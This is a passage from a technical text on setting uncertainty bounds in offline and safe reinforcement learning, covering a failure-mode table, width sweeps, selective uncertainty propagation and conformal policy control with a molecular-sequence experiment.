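| Fixed data, too narrow | The policy relies on rarely recorded actions, and earns less than predicted | List the visit counts along its path; test predictions there | Raise the penalty, or keep the baseline's action where data are scarce |
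| Fixed data, too wide | The policy avoids well-recorded actions and doesn't improve with more data | Find the width at which the decision changes | Tighten the bound; compare both policies under the same model |
| Safe control, too narrow | Errors exceed the allowed margin, even if no accident follows | Test the largest error per trajectory in a simulator or under a safe policy | Return to the last safe policy and recalibrate |
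| Safe control, too wide | No new action passes the safety test | Calculate how many measurements the first new action needs | Measure more at safe points; justify a smaller noise or slope limit |

The first symptom is the lock-in described earlier, and average performance can hide it.

*Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL* (Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to tighten a wide bound when the data are fixed. The usual interval for an action's value includes the uncertainty about everything that happens afterwards. But if two actions lead to the same next states equally often, uncertainty about later values cancels when the agent compares the two actions. The method therefore counts later uncertainty only to the extent that the new policy changes the distribution of next states. For example, if later values are uncertain by up to 2 and the new policy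 shifts the next-state distribution by an L1 distance of 0.1, later uncertainty adds at most $0.1\times2 = 0.2$ to the comparison, plus an allowance for error in the estimated shift. The method could help an online shop where most searches are unrelated to the previous one, although the paper's experiments used only small artificial problems.

### Sweeping the width

Where failures are cheap, the designer can multiply the width by a range of factors, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and compare the results:

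1. Run the agent many times at each factor, in several versions of the environment.
2. Record the average result and the worst few per cent of runs.
3. If the best factor is at either end of the range, extend the range.
4. Choose a factor whose neighbours also do well, and prefer the wider one if the averages are close.
5. Measure the chosen factor again on new runs, since the winning result is partly luck.

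If the best factor is far below 1, the inequality behind the formula is probably loose, or the runs are too short to show rare failures. If it is well above 1, one of the formula's assumptions is probably wrong, such as the noise level or a fixed environment. The designer should then correct the assumption, because a multiplier that compensates for the error in one environment may not do so in another.

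A sweep cannot be used where a single failure is unacceptable, because it reveals that a width is too narrow only when the agent fails. If a width causes an accident in 1 per cent of runs, the 3,000 runs needed to support an accident rate of 0.001 would cause about 30 accidents. The SafeOpt experiments could include thousands of unsafe runs only because the functions were artificial.

In such cases, the designer can test a range of widths in a simulator and add a margin for the difference between the simulator and the real system. On the real system, the designer can start with a policy known to be safe and narrow the bound only when data collected under that policy supports it, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do.

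Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the policy instead of adjusting the width. They cap the ratio of the new policy's probability for each action to the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes a risky action 10 per cent of the time and the new one 90 per cent, and there is only one other action. With a cap of 1, each action has a probability of 0.1 before rescaling, so the combined policy takes the risky action half the time. They raise the cap step by step from its lowest value, estimate the risk from the safe policy's reweighted data, and stop before the estimate exceeds the permitted level. Choosing the highest cap that looks safe would favour caps whose risk is underestimated, so they prove a guarantee that covers the whole search.

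In a simulated search for useful molecular sequences, an agent without this limit soon produced invalid sequences more than 80 per cent of the time. A moderate limit slightly improved the final results, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials. The guarantee covers average risk, with an allowance for how much one observation can change the chosen limit. The practical version approximates the weights. The guarantee also assumes that the agent's actions don't change which situations it meets later. They usually do in a decision process, so the designer of a robot or a treatment policy would need a further argument to rely on the guarantee.
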